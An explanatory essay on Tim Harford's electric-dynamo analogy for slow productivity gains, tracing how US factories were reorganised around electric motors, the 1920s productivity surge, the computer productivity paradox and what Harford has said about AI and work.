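# Tim Harford's electric dynamo analogy and slow productivity gains from AI

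## Harford's dynamo story and the productivity paradox

The electric dynamo analogy is a historical argument about why a powerful new technology may take decades to make an economy more productive. American factories could buy electric motors from the early 1880s, but productivity in US manufacturing surged only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, drew the comparison with computers in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity, but in David's title it stands for electric power in factories. Tim Harford, an English economist and journalist who writes the Undercover Economist column in the Financial Times, has retold David's account since at least 2007, and people now apply it to AI.

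### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people get better at their jobs, but it also rises when each of them simply has more machinery to work with. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after growth in measured inputs, such as labour and capital, has been counted. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods, builds its TFP figures on a formula that the MIT economist Robert Solow published in 1957:

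TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Each share is the fraction of the value of output that pays for that input, and the two add up to one. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 2 per cent with a share of 0.3, and labour by 1 per cent with a share of 0.7. The inputs account for 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 points of the growth, so TFP has grown by 1.7 per cent. Labour productivity has grown by about 2 per cent, of which 1.7 points come from TFP and 0.3 from the extra capital per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put actual TFP growth in the US private business sector at 0.8 per cent for 2025.

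The formula assumes that competitive markets pay each input the value of what it adds, and that doubling every input would double output. Solow described the leftover as technical change, but the bureau points out that it also includes better management and economies of scale. This matters for Harford's story because a factory that gets more out of the same machines and hours by rearranging them will show higher TFP, even if it has bought no new technology that year.

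Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads to most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives the watermill, steam engine, internal combustion engine and dynamo as examples, and adds the computer. He argues that using such a technology well requires new plant, skills, forms of organisation and even laws, and that putting them all in place typically takes decades.

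### Solow's remark

In July 1987 Solow reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, for the New York Times Book Review. His review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, contains the much-quoted line "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He made the remark in passing and gave no data for it. He made a more substantive claim in the sentence before it, that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had coincided with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) quotes both sentences.

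Solow was accusing the two authors of a "cop-out". They believed in a revolution in programmable automation, but wrote that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because that would depend on how effectively firms used the new machines. David and Harford went on to make an uncomfortably similar argument. Solow seems to have found it too convenient, and it would be if nobody could point to a technology that had disappointed for decades before raising productivity, but David offered the electric dynamo as an example.

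US labour productivity grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the first rate and about 58 at the second. TFP growth nearly stopped, falling from about 1.4 per cent a year between 1890 and 1966 to 0.04 per cent between 1966 and 1989 on David's measure, which adjusts for the changing quality of labour and capital. These dates put the start of the slowdown well before the personal computer, so the puzzle was why computers had not ended it. Economists named this the productivity paradox, and David says it became the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century almost overnight.

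### Harford's tellings, 2007 to 2017

Harford's column "The Shock of the New" appeared in Slate in June 2007, a month after the death of Alfred Chandler, a historian who had traced how railways and the telegraph made giant corporations possible. Harford thought information technology would also reorganise business, but more gradually than a decade of hype had suggested, and he used David's paper to explain why. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Factory owners had replaced their steam engines with electric machines and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The gains came when they moved to a single floor, arranged the machines in the order of production, and gave each worker a motor to start and stop at will.

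Harford treats the change as social as well as architectural, because workers who made more decisions needed more training and different contracts. He also reports a cause from outside the factory. The First World War led to immigration controls that cut off the supply of cheap, untrained labour. US manufacturing productivity then grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. Harford does not specify whether he means labour productivity or TFP, but the surge that David tied to electric motors was in TFP. Harford's column draws a lesson of patience and does not mention Solow.

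Solow does appear in Harford's next version of the story. The BBC first broadcast "Dynamo", an episode of Harford's World Service series *Fifty Things That Made the Modern Economy*, on 15 July 2017, and his accompanying BBC article, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, followed that summer. Harford starts with the dotcom crash of 2000, goes back to Solow's remark, explains total factor productivity and says that it grew more slowly in the 1980s than in the Great Depression. He then turns to electricity for a hint about what was going on. The history, which in 2007 had been a caution against hype, now also serves as a possible solution to the productivity paradox.

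The article is also fairer to the factory owners. By 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and until about 1910 plenty of businessmen looked at the new system and chose steam. Harford says they did not want to scrap capital they had already paid for, and perhaps struggled to imagine a factory in which everything had to change. An owner reluctant to scrap equipment is behaving sensibly and will switch when the old engine wears out or the price of power drops, but one who cannot imagine the new factory needs to see somebody else's working. Harford does not weigh the two reasons against each other. In his account, both obstacles gave way because mains electricity became cheaper and more reliable, wages soared, and ideas about layout spread as more owners figured them out.

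The later technologies in the BBC article are computers and the web. Harford does not mention AI, so anyone who cites the article as a statement about AI is extending his argument. He writes that by 2000, about fifty years after the first computer program, productivity was "picking up a bit", and that the companies that gained from computers were the ones willing to reorganise. He adds that when electric power was as old as the web was in 2017, factory owners were still attached to steam. The BBC, in its summary of the episode, suggests that the computer revolution may be "just beginning".

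*What we get wrong about technology* (Harford, 2017), a Financial Times essay from the same summer, has a wider subject, and the dynamo is one case among several. It opens with the film *Blade Runner*, in which a detective falls for an android indistinguishable from a woman and then calls her from a payphone. Harford thinks people imagine one astonishing invention and forget that everything around it would change too, and that they also overlook cheap inventions such as paper and barbed wire. The shipping container illustrates both points. It was a plain steel box, and the achievement of Malcom McLean, the entrepreneur behind it, was to change the ships, trucks and ports around it.

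The essay is gloomier about computers than the BBC article. Harford reports David's suggestion that their full benefits were still to come, but concedes that the productivity statistics "have yet to display anything like a 1920s breakthrough". He mentions AI in passing, first in a list of technologies that excite venture capitalists and again among several guesses about the future. His closest thing to a forecast is that future technologies, whatever they are, will probably require us to change to accommodate them, as the factories did.

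Harford's closing example doesn't quite fit his dynamo story. "Jennifer" is a voice in a warehouse worker's earpiece that dictates each movement, down to splitting a pick of thirteen items into five, five and three. Harford likens it to the dynamo because it lets managers reshape the workplace. But by his account the electric motor gave workers more control over their machines, while Jennifer takes the thinking out of their work. Reorganisation can evidently raise output whether it gives workers more control or less, and the dynamo story doesn't show which to expect from a new technology.

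Harford later shortened the essay for the magazine of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank. In that version, *What we get wrong about technology*, he admits he knows as little about the future of technology as anyone else, and he draws from the dynamo a question to ask of any invention: to make it work, "what else will have to change?"

### The argument in steps

Harford tells stories and does not number his premises. Laid end to end, though, the versions share an argument:

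1. The technology is powerful.
2. Fitted into the old system, it yields little.
3. The large gains need a redesign of that system.
4. Redesign is slow.
5. So weak productivity figures in the early years do not show that the technology is weak.

In the BBC article, Harford gives a physical explanation for the second step. Small steam engines were very inefficient, so a steam factory had to have one big engine and send its power everywhere through shafts and belts. Small electric motors worked fine, so an owner could put power exactly where each machine needed it. An owner who replaced one big engine with one big motor lost that advantage and got a machine that was, as Harford told Dave Nussbaum in an interview, "a bit more efficient and maybe slightly cheaper".

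Nussbaum's *Fifty Ways to Leave Your Economy Fundamentally Transformed*, the same interview, gives the fullest list of what had to change in the third and fourth steps: workflow, architecture, extra tools, and the recruitment, education, training and pay of workers. A firm that made only some of these changes might gain little. Harford also said on the EconTalk podcast, as transcribed in Kling's *Tim Harford and Russ Roberts*, that such changes are very hard to predict and occasionally "quite wrenching", which seems a better explanation of the delay than stupidity.

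The first step is the weak one, at least for anyone living through the early years. We know that electricity was powerful because we know what happened in the 1920s. A sceptic in 1900 had the same disappointing figures but couldn't tell a slow success from a failure. The argument therefore shows only that poor statistics don't prove a technology is poor, since a technology that really is poor would produce poor statistics too. David thought the dynamo was a legitimate reason to say, in 1990, that it was perhaps too soon to be disappointed with computers, but he denied that he was predicting a surge.

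Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed seven explanations for the paradox, and a lag like the one with electricity is the fifth. Others are that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to matter much, that statisticians measure output badly in the industries that use computers most, such as finance, and that computers are less productive than people think. Harford discusses only the lag in his BBC article, but in his Financial Times essay he also quotes the economist Robert Gordon, who holds that innovation since 1970 has been narrower and shallower than in the century before.

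### Thirty, forty or fifty years

Harford gives three different lengths for the lag. He measures each to the productivity surge of the 1920s, but from a different starting point.

| Harford's figure | Where | Start | Years to 1920–1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "four decades" | Slate, 2007 | Generating stations in New York and London, 1881 | 39 to 48 |
| "nearly 50 years old" | BBC, 2017 | Not stated; his own dates allow the light bulb (about 1879) or the first motors driving factory machinery (1883) | 41 to 50, or 37 to 46 |
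| "30-year delay" | Harford, 2017 | The "late 1800s", when electricity was "poised to take off"; the 1890s in the short version | About 30 from 1890 |

The fifty-year figure is the age of the technology when manufacturers had worked out how to use it, which is not quite the same as a delay. It fits best at the end of the 1920s, since Devine (1983) puts 1929 at 45 years after the first use of electric motors in a factory. Readers can easily mistake it for a waiting time. In August 2017, for example, a factory-automation site published a column about Harford's article under the title *Let's not wait 50 years* (Stonestreet, 2017).

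The thirty-year figure depends on the judgement that the technology was ready in the 1890s and only the factories were not. But by David's account, the main technical parts of a universal electricity supply came together only around 1902 or 1903, and the price of power fell slowly until then, so some of the thirty years went on finishing the technology. The delay from 1903 to the 1920s was closer to twenty years.

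Applying the lag to another technology means choosing a starting point again. For computers, Harford counts from the first program, around 1950, so a fifty-year lag would end around 2000. David's comparison starts with the microprocessor, in about 1971, so the lag would end around 2021. If counted from the release of the web's code in 1991, it would end in 2041.

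## How factories were rebuilt around electric motors

Between about 1880 and 1930, American manufacturers used four arrangements for getting power to their machines, and the large gains came late in the sequence. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed this sequence from what engineers of the time reported in trade journals and at technical meetings. Nobody counted how many factories used each arrangement, so his dates for their spread are inferences, though well-supported ones.

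### From line shaft to unit drive

In the oldest arrangement, a steam engine or water wheel turned a line shaft, a metal rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts ran all day, even if only one machine was working. Engineers estimated that between a third and three quarters of the engine's power was used to turn the shafting. A breakdown could stop every machine in the building, and fire could spread between floors through the belt holes. Overhead belts blocked the light and left no room for travelling cranes. One engineer complained in 1895 that getting heavy pieces in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting them.

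The first electric factories changed only the machine that turned the shaft. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a visiting professor found motors in the basement beside the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The switch made sense because a dam upriver gave the owners cheap power, and wires were the easiest way to bring it in. But the friction, layout, fire risk and pace of work inside such a mill stayed the same.

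Switching from steam to electricity saved little because fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. An owner who cut fuel use by a quarter would have lowered total costs by three quarters of one per cent at most, and many owners couldn't expect even that. The engineer Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but that large steam engines were still cheaper in big plants.

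In group drive, one motor turns a short shaft that serves several machines. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt it, complaining that they hadn't thought of using electricity to distribute power inside a plant. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. With group drive, a manager could switch off a department that had no work. This and the shorter shafts typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent.

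Buildings could also change shape. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main block, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft. Owners could group related operations in one shop and do without the belt holes, and many then paid less for fire insurance. If a shaft broke, only one shop stopped.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafting, but it usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. The machines in a group rarely all ran at full load at once, so a shared motor only had to meet their average load plus a margin. Separate motors each had to meet their own machine's peak load, so their total capacity was often five to seven times as great. According to Devine, unit drive was only slightly cheaper overall when energy, upkeep and equipment were counted together.

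Owners who paid for electric motors could put a machine anywhere. They could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the others. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area. Cranes could travel over any part of the floor, and skylights let in light and air. Roofs no longer had to hold up shafting, so they could be lighter and cheaper.

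F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summed up manufacturers' reports in 1901 by saying that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because firms with disappointing results had less reason to speak up at a technical meeting, but it was still much larger than anything an owner could save on coal. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times the power.

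Workers may have gained less control over their pace than Harford suggests. A line-shaft operator could already stop a machine by working a clutch or shifting a belt, but lacked a steady speed and a wide choice of speeds, both of which individual motors could provide. Wiring also suited Henry Ford's assembly line better than shafts did, and workers on that line had a better-lit factory but less say over the pace. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, count the speed-up of work on such lines among the sources of high output in the 1920s.

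### The surge of the 1920s

Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, stressed that the share took two decades to rise from under 5 per cent to about half. Electrification did little to raise manufacturing productivity before then. David's longer treatment, *Computer and Dynamo*, imagines people in 1900 remarking that dynamos were everywhere "but in the economic statistics".

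Productivity eventually rose sharply in response to electrification. Total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919. David and Wright put its growth between 1919 and 1929 at more than 5 per cent a year. They use estimates by the economist John Kendrick, which imply that TFP rose 76 per cent over the decade in manufacturing, compared with 22 per cent in the private domestic economy as a whole.

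In Kendrick's indexes, which Devine reprints, manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by 8 per cent. Little of the growth in output therefore came from added labour or capital. The growth rates below are calculated from the same indexes.

| Period | Output per hour worked, % a year | Output per unit of capital, % a year |
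|---|---|---|
| 1879–1889 | 2.4 | −2.5 |
| 1889–1899 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| 1899–1909 | 1.3 | −1.6 |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 1929–1937 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1937–1948 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 1948–1953 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Harford's claim in the BBC article that manufacturing productivity soared "in a way never seen before or since" holds for every period in the table, but the series stops in 1953, so it can't be used to check later decades. The claim would be wrong about the whole economy. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) estimates that TFP in the private domestic economy grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s, and faster again after the war, at 2.2 per cent a year between 1960 and 1973. Manufacturing supplied about three quarters of the economy's TFP growth in the 1920s but made up only about a quarter of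 the economy.

For forty years manufacturers had been getting less and less output from each unit of capital, but this trend reversed in the 1920s. David and Wright find that the ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of 17 major industry groups during that decade, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that electrified more tended to save more capital. A factory without shafting could use a lighter building, lost less time to stoppages and processed more material with the same machines each day. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, add that placing machines in order of production left fewer half-finished goods waiting between them.

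Some of the capital had only moved from factories to power companies, though, because a factory that bought its electricity no longer needed its own engines and generators. The manufacturing figures in the table overstate the gains because they leave purchased power out of the inputs. David later counted purchased energy as an input and still found that TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, which had already done exceptionally well in the decade before.

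The break may also have been less sudden than decade averages suggest. When Ristuccia and Solomou separated the long-run trend in labour productivity from the business cycle, they found that the trend had steepened mostly between 1906 and 1924, then levelled off at a higher rate of growth. If so, the improvement began while group drive was still common, and part of the 1920s surge was an ordinary boom. David and Wright deny that the break is an artefact of the cycle. In their regressions, trend growth in output per hour rises from 1.5 per cent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 per cent in 1919–1929. But it is hard to distinguish a boom from a lasting change by fitting a trend to ten years of fast growth, so the cautious reading is that the 5 per cent rate overstates what the new factories achieved by themselves.

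### Why it took so long

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old plants that still worked. Suppose a steam factory can make an article for 90 cents in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric factory could make it for 75 cents, plus 20 cents to pay for the building and equipment. The owner of the steam factory should keep it, because it is already paid for. Someone with no factory should build the electric one, because they would have to spend the 20 cents either way. Devine's evidence fits this explanation. Few manufacturers were willing to write off working equipment early, and power companies found it easier to sell to firms that were putting up new buildings. Many more firms were building in the 1920s, when investment was high.

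Electricity was expensive or hard to get for much of the period. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity on site, so going electric usually meant buying a power plant as well. By 1919 they bought the current for 57 per cent of their motor capacity from utilities. Steam turbines had made large stations much cheaper to run, and alternating current let them serve distant customers. Utilities had also largely moved from town to state regulation, which allowed them to build regional networks. David and Wright say factory electrification gained its real momentum in the years after 1914–1917, when utility rates fell substantially in real terms.

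Factory owners with cheap electricity still needed machines built to use it. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary, and many jobs needed several speeds. The fixed speed mattered less as manufacturers bought more specialised machines that each did one kind of work.

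Redesigning a factory also took skills that many firms lacked, and even experts disagreed about what to install. F. H. Penney, a General Electric engineer, wrote in 1926 that choosing between group and unit drive was difficult without knowing all the operating conditions. Some utilities saw a business opportunity in providing this expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, and its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to sell the whole service. Ford also helped by being unusually open about how the company's assembly lines worked.

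Wages do more to explain why the surge came in the 1920s than why it hadn't come earlier. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. After 1920, with the immigration controls that Harford mentions in force, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

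David and Wright find that output per hour and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries. If employers had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per hour would have risen most where output per unit of capital did worst. David and Wright infer that the new factories and the new labour practices reinforced each other. For example, an electrified plant was easier to disrupt, so a reliable worker was worth more in it.

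Harford suspects a failure of imagination, and there was certainly some in the early years. Before the 1890s, most manufacturers saw electricity only as a good way to bring power to a factory. An engineer at the motor maker Crocker-Wheeler recalled that the first customers bought motors to save coal and only later noticed the other savings. But Crocker published his figures in 1901, and by 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. By then, anyone who read the trade press could have imagined the new factory. The next fifteen years of delay look much more like sound calculation by owners who had working steam plants, expensive electricity and machines built for belts. However, most of the surviving testimony comes from engineers and salesmen. Owners who decided against electric motors seldom explained why in print, so nobody can be sure how many had calculated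 the costs.

### How much of the surge was due to the motors

David estimated that annual TFP growth in manufacturing rose by five percentage points, and that the growth of motor capacity accounts for about half of that rise. He compared industries to see whether those that added motors fastest also had the largest increases in TFP growth. Motor capacity is a sensible measure because a factory that switched from group to unit drive needed several times as much of it, so the estimate partly reflects the reorganisation. But it also reflects the building of new factories in general. A firm that built a factory in 1925 got new machinery, and perhaps better managers, along with its motors, and the comparison can easily attribute the whole productivity gain to the motors.

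David and Wright think the spread of the 1920s productivity gains across so many industries points to common causes. They borrow a distinction from the economist Arnold Harberger, who wrote that productivity can rise like yeast, which lifts the whole loaf, or like mushrooms, which pop up in particular spots for separate reasons. They think productivity in the 1920s rose like yeast, and they attribute much of that rise to electricity, though they also give the labour market a large role.

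Bakker and colleagues accept that TFP growth was broad but conclude that benefits spilling over from electricity into other industries did not drive it. An earlier version of their paper, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, denies, in Harberger's terms, that a "yeast process" from electricity caused the growth. Their test is much like David's but uses new figures for 1899 to 1941, which give more weight to the rising education of workers and so leave less growth to be explained by technology. They prefer to explain the growth by how readily better firms could displace worse ones in the American economy. They also concede that economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers and that their results should be treated with caution. Neither their test nor David's can settle the question, because both infer the effect of motors from differences between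 industries that varied in many other ways.

In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Citations can show whether electrical inventions prompted further inventions in other fields, but not whether a factory with motors made more goods per hour, so their question is only loosely connected to the dynamo story.

*Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, by Ristuccia and Solomou, compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Trend growth in labour productivity picked up between the wars in the United States, Britain and Japan. French productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and stagnated in the 1930s. They found no significant acceleration in Germany, although German factories were adopting electricity at much the same rate as British and French ones. In 2002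 the two economists had been more favourable to the theory, describing the acceleration as common to every country they studied except Germany. Germany is an awkward test because of how the war and its aftermath affected its industry, but the British and French cases also show that the size and timing of the gains varied a good deal.

Their most detailed test uses 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. If electricity raised labour productivity, industries where electricity use per worker grew fastest should have improved most. The correlation was only 0.22, so differences in electrification account for about 5 per cent of the differences in productivity growth. But the test covers only five years, during a depression, and the gains might have come later. Electricity use also doesn't show whether a factory had changed its layout, which is where Devine's engineers found most of the gain.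 If many British firms were running new motors in old factories, the correlation would be weak. However, this argument could be used to explain away almost any disappointing result unless somebody measures the reorganisation separately from the technology.

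## Reorganising work for computers and AI

The similarity between computers and electric motors doesn't prove that computers will follow the same course, though people have read David's paper that way. The History News Network's summary of one retelling, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, adds in its headline that "the same will prove true of information technology." Harford's BBC article on electricity offers better evidence, from studies of individual companies by Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Lorin Hitt of the University of Pennsylvania. Harford drew on these studies to claim that computers had benefited companies that were willing to reorganise by decentralising decisions, outsourcing work and streamlining their supply chains.

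### What Brynjolfsson and Hitt found

In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt review their own and others' research. They first used data on more than 300 large firms from 1988 to 1992 to estimate a production function, an equation that predicts a firm's output from its inputs. They separated computers from other capital, and computer staff from other workers, and allowed for differences between years, industries and firms. Most estimates of this kind imply that each dollar's worth of computers added more than 60 cents a year to output. Because computers lose value quickly, a firm needs about 42 cents a year for each dollar's worth to cover the cost of owning them, but they still seemed to earn well above that.

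If computers earned such high returns, firms should have kept buying them until the extra return disappeared. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the extra return was partly an illusion, because firms were also paying for complementary investment, meaning the redesign, training and new procedures without which a new technology yields little. Accountants don't list most of this spending as an asset, so the estimated return on computers includes the return on this spending.

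Their next study supports this reading. It compared changes in computer use and productivity at more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the benefits of computers roughly matched their cost. Over longer periods the benefits were two to eight times as large, as one would expect if firms took several years to reorganise around their machines. This is the closest parallel to the dynamo story in the research on computers, but the data cover only seven years, too short a period to show a delay of several decades.

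Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. Among the thousand largest American companies, each dollar of ordinary capital was associated with about a dollar of stock market value, but each dollar of computer capital was associated with between $5 and $20. They infer that a typical firm had built up $4 to $19 of unrecorded assets, such as new procedures and trained staff, for every dollar of computers. The range is very wide, and investors may simply have valued good companies highly, and those companies happened to own a lot of computers.

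The two economists and Timothy Bresnahan surveyed about 400 large firms. Those with more computers gave more authority to individuals and teams, employed more educated workers and screened recruits more carefully. Firms in the top half for both computers and decentralisation were about 5 per cent more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

Computers changed how companies dealt with their suppliers and customers. At Baxter, a hospital supplier, sales representatives wrote out orders by hand at a cost of $25 to $35 each, and a large hospital could generate 50,000 orders a year. Baxter built a computer system to save on this paperwork, then used the data on what each hospital held to design stockrooms and refill them automatically. Procter & Gamble, which makes soap and detergent, ran promotions that led shops to stockpile its products, so its factories faced sudden swings in orders.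 It began receiving data straight from shops' checkout scanners, restocked the shops daily and replaced most promotions with steady low prices. Companies also bought more from outside suppliers as ordering became cheaper, and in 1999 General Motors spun off Delphi, a parts division with $28 billion in sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledge that some of the savings from cheaper purchasing only moved money from suppliers to buyers.

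The case most like an electrified factory is a medical manufacturer identified as MacroMed. It bought flexible, computer-controlled equipment to make a greater variety of products, and it gave workers the authority to schedule the machines. The results were disappointing at first. Workers had learned on the old equipment to avoid stopping a machine to change products, and the new machines were flexible enough for them to keep working in much the same way. Managers eventually started again at a new site with young, handpicked employees who hadn't learned the old habits. This worked so well that they had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. American manufacturers had also found it easier to electrify new buildings than old ones, but MacroMed's obstacle was what its workers knew, which could not be written off in the accounts like an old building.

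A single case can't show how common this was, and the correlations in larger samples may not be causal. Well-run firms may buy more computers, decentralise more and be more productive without any of these causing the others. In 1997 Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske found that plants with advanced manufacturing technology were more productive, but had commonly been more productive before they installed it. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to address the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a firm's spending on computers but should not affect its output in any other way. This usually raised their estimates of computers' effect on output. They admit, though, that good instruments are scarce and that causation probably runs in both directions.

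They also found that the estimated benefit of computers fell by about half when they controlled for all lasting differences between firms. They take this as a sign that slow-changing organisational practices matter a great deal. But good management also changes slowly and could explain the same result, and the two effects can't be separated with these data. Harford's claim that reorganisation explained which companies gained is therefore plausible, and MacroMed shows how it could happen, but the claim is stronger than the statistics support.

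### The revival of the late 1990s

By the time Harford wrote about these studies, US productivity growth had revived and faded again. David reports that output per hour grew by only 0.83 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996, even more slowly than in the years when Solow made his remark. Growth then rose to roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before petering out, according to Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. This revival may have been the computer's equivalent of the 1920s, but it was modest, falling slightly short of the 3.4 per cent average for the quarter-century after 1948.

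Computers clearly contributed to the revival. Economists who had estimated that computers added about 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth in the 1970s and 1980s put the figure at 1.0 or 1.1 points for the late 1990s. However, the productivity gains were concentrated in the industries that made computers, which is a problem for a theory about the firms that used them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reply that the split between makers and users depends on how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. If an insurance company spends the same amount on computers each year while their price halves, statisticians will record it as using twice as much computing, so it has to produce more insurance just to keep its measured productivity from falling. This is a fair point, but it also means that economists can't use the industry figures to confirm that users had reorganised successfully.

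The estimate of 0.3 points is itself the basis of a rival explanation of the productivity paradox. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that computers were still too small a part of the economy's capital to add much to growth, however well firms used them. The calculation multiplies the growth of an input by its share of national income. Sichel's later figures for 1987 to 1993, which David cites, have computer hardware growing at about 17 per cent a year with a share of 0.9 per cent, and software at about 15 per cent with a share of 0.7 per cent:

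(0.009 × 17) + (0.007 × 15) ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

On this account, a theory of slow reorganisation is unnecessary, because even very rapid growth in something so small adds little. David accepted that this might be true but said it did not explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed. He also pointed out that the calculation assumes computers earn only a normal return and bring no benefits beyond the firms that buy them, which would be strange for such a promising technology.

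The two explanations are compatible. Electric motors also supplied only a small share of factory power at first, and the slow growth of that share was part of David's own account. The productivity revival doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because by the late 1990s firms had both more computers and more practice using them.

### What Harford says about AI

In a talk in London in October 2023, Harford told the story of the dynamo in factories, then considered whether computers, the internet, smartphones and AI could change the world as much. "My guess is yes," he said, according to Mind the Product's *What we get wrong about technology by Tim Harford* (2023). He added that it takes a long time to work out how to use such tools and that "in the end, we will bend to fit the technology". He put no date or number on this guess. He also thought AI could make jobs either more creative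 or less skilled, and that people can choose which.

Harford's newspaper columns on AI mostly draw on inventions other than the dynamo. In the two from 2026, he mentions neither David nor electric motors and does not forecast AI's effect on productivity. The two columns extend his argument about reorganising work but weaken it in places.

In a Financial Times column published by mid-February 2024, Harford compared generative AI to the spreadsheet. Office Watch's *Spreadsheets are a warning about the future of AI* summarises his argument that the spreadsheet automated tedious tasks and gave workers new abilities, but that people who didn't understand it misused it. A passage reproduced in ArnoldIT's *Is AI Another VisiCalc Moment?* (2024) lists some of the resulting errors: famous economists failed to select the right cells, an investment bank used the wrong formula in a risk calculation,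 and biologists typed gene names that Excel turned into dates. Harford finds the parallel with generative AI "alarmingly on the nose".

Harford had told the spreadsheet's history at more length in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer rub out and rewrite a grid of numbers each time one changed, and wrote a program to do it instead. VisiCalc went on sale in October 1979 and was an almost immediate hit. Harford cites figures from the Planet Money podcast showing that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980, but 600,000 more accountants. As arithmetic became cheaper, people wanted more of it, and the work left for humans needed more judgement. These figures can't isolate the effect of the spreadsheet, because the economy also grew a lot over that period.

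The spreadsheet is a very different precedent from the dynamo. It didn't take forty years to become useful to accountants, presumably because one person could start using it without anybody else having to change. Checking for errors took longer to spread. Accountants had developed ways of catching errors over centuries, but the people who took up spreadsheets mostly didn't use these methods. Like the dynamo, the spreadsheet arrived before the practices it needed, but this led to bad decisions rather than a long delay.

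### When saved time turns into more work

Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, a column first published on 4 March, starts with an ethnographic study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which closely followed how technology workers went about their work. The workers felt that generative AI made them far more capable, but also busier and less able to switch off. They took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues, did small pieces of work during what had been breaks, and kept several jobs going at once. Harford writes that "the minutes are amazing but the hours are terrible". As he reports it, the study is about how the work felt and doesn't show how much more the workers produced. Technology workers may also be unusually keen users of AI.

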